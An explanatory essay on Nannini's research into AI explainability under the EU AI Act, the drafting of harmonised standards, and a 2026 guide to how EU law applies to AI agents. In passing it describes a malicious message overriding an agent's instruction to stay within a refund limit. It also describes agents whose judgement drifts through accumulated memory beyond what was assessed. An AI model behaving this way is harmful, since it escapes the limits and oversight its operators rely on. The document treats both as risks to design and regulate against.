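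The best explanation also depends on the setting. Engineers who monitor a system internally can use very specific, technical explanations. Nannini says accuracy may not be the first priority in this setting, because nobody will use these explanations to judge legal compliance. This is hard to accept, since an engineer who trusts a wrong explanation will fix the wrong part of the system.

An oversight body needs detailed and accurate information, which confidentiality agreements can protect. For the hiring software, it might ask for error rates by sex and age and records of how the vendor tested the model. The applicant needs an explanation that she can understand and use to contest the result. Giving her one also poses the greatest risks to the company's secrets and reputation.

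The paper is inconsistent about how detailed explanations for affected people should be. The text says they may need more granular explanations than engineers or inspectors, while the main diagram suggests less granular ones to avoid overwhelming non-experts. Both can be right about different kinds of detail, since an applicant needs a lot of information about her own application and very little about the model's architecture.

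Nannini suggests disclosing selected parts of a system to reduce the conflict with secrecy. A lender could reveal how certain variables affect credit approval, publish figures on accuracy and contested decisions, or release anonymised sample cases. TEFT can help a company identify whom each disclosure would benefit or harm, but it has no thresholds for deciding between them, and Nannini calls it a conceptual tool that needs empirical refinement. Under C-203/22, a judge weighs a claimed secret against the person's right to know, which resolves part of this problem.

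### What the Act leaves unclear

Nannini identifies four ambiguities in the Act:

1. It does not specify which parts of a system require a technical explanation, or in how much detail.
2. It gives providers and deployers little guidance on how to carry out explanation procedures in practice.
3. It gives affected people and consumer bodies too small a role in oversight.
4. It does not settle how far transparency duties should vary with a system's risk, and leaves many lower-risk systems to voluntary codes.

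He adds that the Act has no measures for judging whether an explanation is relevant, complete or useful. The first two points are real ambiguities that technical standards could largely resolve. The last two are closer to disagreements with lawmakers' choices. For example, the Act is fairly clear that few duties apply to most lower-risk systems, and some scholars defend that approach. Lauritz Munch and colleagues, whom Nannini also cites, argue that high-stakes decisions warrant a right to an explanation but low-stakes ones may not.

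Nannini reports a more basic objection that Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues raised in 2023. Using the example of AI that supervises exams, they showed how a provider could meet the Act's transparency and human oversight requirements with thorough documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures, without XAI techniques or a model that is transparent by design. If they are right, the Act creates much less demand for explainability research than many researchers expected.

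Their finding concerns what lets a deployer use and supervise a system, not what an individual can demand under Article 86. An instruction manual cannot show why the accounting applicant came 140th, so somebody has to examine her case. This may not require a sophisticated technique. For example, the employer could add two years of experience to her CV and run the software again, if the vendor's product allows it.

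### Explanations as a source of risk

Explanations can also cause harm. *Nullius in explanans* (Nannini, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) combines a literature review with a thematic analysis to catalogue the ethical risks of explainable AI. The title adapts the Royal Society's motto *nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it".

The technical risks concern the robustness, fairness and evaluation of explanation methods. In the hiring case, a method that is not robust might give different reasons to two applicants with almost identical CVs. An unfair method might describe the model's behaviour less accurately for women than for men. Without a sound way to evaluate explanations, the employer might not notice either problem.

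Contextual risks arise from the setting in which people give and receive explanations, and they include problems with security, accountability and reception. An accurate explanation could reveal another candidate's personal data, or nobody at the company might take responsibility for a wrong one. A recruiter might find the explanations so convincing that he stops questioning the scores. A better algorithm would not prevent most of these failures.

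Nannini, Huyskes and colleagues therefore propose a risk assessment in several layers, each with strategies for intervention, management and documentation within an organisation. This treats an explanation tool as something that needs its own safety checks, whereas a company might otherwise assume it is a safeguard and not examine it further. They acknowledge that the framework is theoretical and illustrate it with a conceptual case study. A trial in a real company would be needed to show whether staff catch more bad explanations when they use it.

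Other researchers share the concern. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that poor explanations can lead to wrong decisions, privacy violations, manipulation and lower adoption of AI. Critics could go further and say that a right to explanation is inherently misleading, because people are promised the reason for a decision but get whatever the company chooses to tell them. In 2022, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues made the related argument that post hoc explanations fail when the giver and the recipient have opposing interests, partly because the giver can choose among many possible explanations.

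Counterfactuals reduce this problem because an inspector can test whether one is true, but a company can still choose which one to report. Suppose either two more years of audit experience or a man's name on the same CV would have put the applicant in the top 20. The employer could truthfully tell her about the experience and leave out the name. She could not detect the omission from the letter, but an authority with access to the software could find it by changing the names on a few hundred CVs. In Margot Kaminski's reading of the GDPR, which Nannini also reviews, individuals receive meaningful information about decisions, while regulators and outside experts can examine the system in more depth.

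## European AI standards and the law on AI agents

The AI Act leaves to harmonised standards most of the detail an inspector needs to judge, for example, how much logging, accuracy or explanation is enough in hiring software. In 2023, Nannini criticised the lack of standards on explainability, and he now leads the drafting of several parts of one. In April 2026, he and eight co-authors examined what the Act and its draft standards mean for AI agents, which plan, use external tools and carry out several steps with little human involvement.

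### How a harmonised standard comes about

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the process for the AI Act in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has five stages:

1. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies. It first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, and amended the request in 2025.
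2. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes a draft. More than 1,000 experts contribute through five working groups and the national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but they do not draft or vote.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies have 12 weeks to vote and send comments, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Another 17 partner and liaison organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), can also comment.
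4. JTC 21 revises the draft, and the national bodies normally vote again before publication. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed this up, and six of the most delayed AI drafts can now skip the second vote if the first is positive.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

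Citation creates the presumption of conformity. If a vendor of hiring software follows a cited standard for logging, it can use that to show that its logs are good enough, and an authority that objects has to explain what is still wrong. If no standard has been cited, or the vendor chooses another method, it has to argue from the Act's general wording and cannot be sure that an authority will agree. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so a vendor with excellent logs could still break the rules on training data.

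The Commission's checklist for assessing standards is hard to apply to explainability. Requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and both must concern the product rather than the competence of the people or companies involved. Accuracy fits these criteria well because two laboratories can run the same test data and compare error rates. But explainability in Nannini's sense depends on who receives the explanation and why. A standard can require software to display the factors behind a score, but it is much harder to write a reproducible test of whether a busy recruiter understands them.

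EN 18286, on providers' quality management systems, is the first AI Act standard to complete the process. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The Commission had already ruled out using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in its place. Nannini and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organisation that uses it, while EN 18286 covers risks to people outside the provider.

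### The trustworthiness framework

Nannini's main standards project is prEN 18229, the AI trustworthiness framework ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). His StandICT.eu profile describes him as editor of the five-part series and as leader or co-leader of four parts. The parts correspond to Articles 12 to 15 of the AI Act:

| Part | Subject | Article | Nannini's role in the part |
|---|---|---|---|
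| 1 | Logging | 12 | None listed beyond editing |
| 2 | Transparency | 13 | Project leader |
| 3 | Human oversight | 14 | Co-project leader |
| 4 | Accuracy | 15 | Project leader |
| 5 | Robustness | 15 | Project leader |

The 2026 paper on agents uses working drafts from January, and the part numbers have since changed. The framework then had only two parts, with Part 1 covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covering accuracy and robustness. In March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, listed a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight together. JTC 21 later separated those two subjects. As a result, "prEN 18229-2" refers to accuracy and robustness in the paper but now refers to transparency.

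Nannini has received three StandICT.eu fellowships for this work. They covered co-editing the framework, taking it from public enquiry to the final vote, and preparing the documents that connect several standards to the Act. One such document is Annex ZA, which matches a standard's clauses to the legal requirements they cover. Nannini warns that standards without this documentation may be cited late.

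He also writes that a "four-step transparency procedure" will give providers concrete design obligations that others can verify. The profile does not list the steps, and the public abstract of Part 2 gives only its scope, so it is too early to judge whether the procedure would produce explanations that people can use or just more disclosure.

The framework is still unfinished. Part 1 went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 30 July as the British release date of the human oversight draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the German enquiry on it. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists Parts 1 to 3 as under development. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to complete the delayed standards by the end of 2026, but a catalogue entry for Part 1 gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. That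 would leave about six months for the Commission to cite it and companies to adopt it before the high-risk rules for listed uses apply.

The public draft of Part 1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows how much a standard can add to the Act. A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life, including events that may point to a substantial modification. The provider decides how much traceability the system needs based on its purpose and hazards. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must make sure the logs last long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source.

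The draft defines traceability under Article 12 by what an authority or the provider can verify from the logs. In the earlier hiring case, the logs might show that the software was working as approved when it ranked the accounting applicant 140th, but not why it ranked her there. No other standard will fill this gap directly, because the Commission's request concerns requirements for high-risk systems and their providers, while under Article 86 the deployer has the duty to explain. Part 2 could still help if it requires providers to give employers information they can pass on to applicants.

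### What the law asks of agents

The AI Act does not define "agent", and the draft standards do not treat agents as a separate category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* is a guide for companies that sell AI agents. Nannini and colleagues worked from the text of the Act, the January drafts of the standards, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and the amendments proposed in November 2025. They also used reports from EU bodies and public information on cybersecurity standards.

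Several of the nine authors both write standards and work for companies or other bodies concerned with compliance. Nannini, for example, works at Piccadilly Labs and edits prEN 18229. The paper lists Piercosma Bisconti at DEXAI and Icaro Lab, and StandICT.eu's page for Part 2, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists him as a chair.

Most of the drafts were confidential when the paper was written, so it quotes clause numbers only from the quality management standard, which had finished its public enquiry. For the others, it infers from the Act what any standard under it would have to cover. The public draft of Part 1 supports one of these inferences, that the framework would address substantial modifications, because it tells providers to log the signs of one.

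Their central argument is that an agent's legal duties depend on what it does, not on how its makers built it. Most agents have a similar design, a language model that can call external tools. Three things determine which rules apply: the field in which the agent works, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. The authors apply this to nine categories:

| Agent | Typical actions | Main rules |
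|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, issues refunds | Transparency duties, GDPR; high-risk if part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | High-risk, GDPR |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency duties; Cyber Resilience Act for some products |
| Finance | Checks invoices, triggers payments | GDPR; high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |
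| Sales | Drafts messages, runs advertising | Transparency duties, GDPR, ePrivacy rules |
| Research | Finds and summarises documents | Transparency duties, copyright |
| IT operations | Restarts services, installs patches | Cybersecurity laws; high-risk in critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Suggests diagnoses, summarises records | High-risk as a medical device, GDPR |
| Personal assistant | Drafts email, books travel | Transparency duties, GDPR |

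The table simplifies some cases. It treats healthcare agents as high-risk by definition, but the paper's text limits this to agents that meet the legal definition of a medical device. An agent that only books appointments at a clinic would probably not meet that definition.

Nannini and colleagues organise a provider's work into twelve sequential steps. The basic task, in their view, is to list all of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Whether the product is "really" an agent has no legal consequence, so a company does not need to settle that first.

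### A customer service agent

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent finds the order, checks the refund policy and sends €80 back through the payment system. The inventory for this task includes the shop's customer database, the payment system and the customer's personal data.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires that the customer be told she is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The GDPR governs the use of her data. If the agent works on an online platform, the Digital Services Act may apply too. The company that supplies the underlying language model has separate duties, whether or not it knows about the shop.

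The provider also has to control what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues argue that if refunds are limited to €200, the payment system itself should refuse larger ones. Instructing the model to stay under the limit is not a security control, in their view, because the model may fail to follow the instruction or a malicious message may override it. They derive this from the Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, but it is sensible advice for the shop as well.

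If the shop starts to sell furniture on credit and uses the agent to assess whether customers can afford the instalments, the system becomes high-risk, even though the model and most of the tools stay the same. This is because the Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The system's provider will need risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for use, human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale. A rejected customer may also seek an explanation under Article 86, and the shop would then have to work out which of the agent's many steps affected the result.

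The insurance entry in the Act's high-risk list is narrower than it appears in the table. It covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, so an agent that helped to price furniture insurance would not be high-risk under it.

The change of use can also affect who has the legal duties. If the vendor sold the agent only for customer service and the shop used it to assess credit, Article 25 makes the shop the provider of a high-risk system. Nannini and colleagues advise vendors of general-purpose agents to exclude such uses in their contracts and software, or to design for the most strictly regulated use they can foresee.

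The example supports the central argument, with the qualification that the Act classifies a system largely by the purpose its provider intends, rather than by everything it does or how much a mistake costs. A system that assesses credit for a €100 chair is therefore high-risk, but the agent is not, even if it wrongly refuses a €2,000 refund.

The authors also identify a gap in the safety rules for agents outside the high-risk category. The EU's general product safety law probably does not cover standalone software, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers security but not harm from normal operation. If the shop's agent told a customer that a recalled lamp was safe and the lamp then caused a fire, she might be able to claim compensation, but no general safety rule would have required anyone to check the agent beforehand.

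### Agents whose behaviour drifts

A system undergoes a conformity assessment before sale, but an agent may behave differently months later. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish ordinary adaptation from changes that nobody planned. An agent that chooses among documented tools or looks up a document is doing what its provider tested. Continued training on new customers' data may be a substantial modification if the provider did not assess it in advance. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which an agent gradually changes through accumulated memory or finds new ways to combine its tools.

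Suppose the shop's credit agent keeps notes on past cases. It approves 60% of applicants in January and 50% in June. The June applicants may be poorer, or the notes may have changed the agent's judgement. The provider can tell which only if it saved the January notes, tools and instructions, so that it can run the June applications through both versions several times. If the January version also approves about 50% of them, the drop comes from the applicants, but if it approves about 60%, the agent has changed.

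The authors conclude from this that companies cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. If a provider cannot detect when its agent's behaviour has moved outside the range it assessed, it cannot show that human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and post-market monitoring still meet the Act's requirements. The authors recommend regular snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and rules, automatic alerts when its behaviour exceeds set limits, and a written procedure for deciding when to reassess it.

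The paper's reasoning is mostly sound, but "currently" is wrong because the 2026 amendments have since postponed the requirements to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a company can sell such an agent without meeting them, although the GDPR and other laws still apply.

The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because a system with untraceable behaviour fails a traceability requirement almost by definition. Its practical importance depends on how many agents have this problem, and one with a fixed model, a short list of tools and no memory between customers may not. This also limits the claim that architecture is irrelevant, since whether a provider can fulfil the duties set by an agent's use depends largely on the agent's design.

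A provider might object that the law does not require perfect traceability. The Part 1 draft partly supports this, since it ties the level of traceability to the system's purpose and hazards. Regular statistical checks might be enough for some agents. But the draft also requires logs that help to identify substantial modifications, so a provider could not simply accept that it will never notice one. The authors say that nobody has yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift in systems of several agents, which makes their own remedy difficult to apply in practice.

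Human oversight is also difficult, because one person cannot follow every step of a fast agent, and reviewing an action afterwards does not help much if it is irreversible. Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend human approval before an action when the risk assessment shows that the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable.

### Criticism of the standards

The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues quote this conclusion and respond that the drafts are technology-neutral and cover autonomy, oversight and access to tools. But they concede that important research on attacks against agents appeared too late for the January cybersecurity draft, and that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early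 2026.

Technology-neutral rules have an advantage, since a duty to keep logs applies to both an agent and a simple scoring model. They are less helpful to an engineer who must decide which of an agent's 40 actions mattered. They are also slow to update. EU standards take six years on average to develop, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

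Other critics object to how the standards are made. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot see who the experts work for or read the minutes. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* explains that this matters for the AI Act because the private standards bodies must decide how to protect fundamental rights as well as make technical choices.

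The logging draft, for example, includes interference with fundamental rights in its definition of harm, and irreversible harm can require logs to be stored for longer. Somebody must therefore decide whether an unfair refusal of credit is irreversible. If they decide it is not, the logs may be deleted before the customer discovers that she has a complaint. An engineer can say what storage costs, but engineering expertise does not determine how long a person should be able to challenge a decision.

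The Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire, which found that more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. It added that the EU funds organisations representing consumers, workers, small companies and the environment, and that small business and trade union representatives lead groups within JTC 21. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, it said, and Parliament and member states can object after a standard is cited.

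These are real safeguards, but the headcount is weak evidence of balance, because a company that can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years has more influence than a charity that sends comments once. The Commission also holds no official statistics on experts' employers, and its reply leaves out how many people answered the questionnaire and whether "independents" include consultants. The Commission acknowledges that the organisations it funds still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

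The Commission defended the secrecy of drafts and minutes by arguing that they have no legal effect, so a 2024 Court of Justice ruling on public access to harmonised standards does not cover them. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided this point. She closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission (2026) reply. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed.
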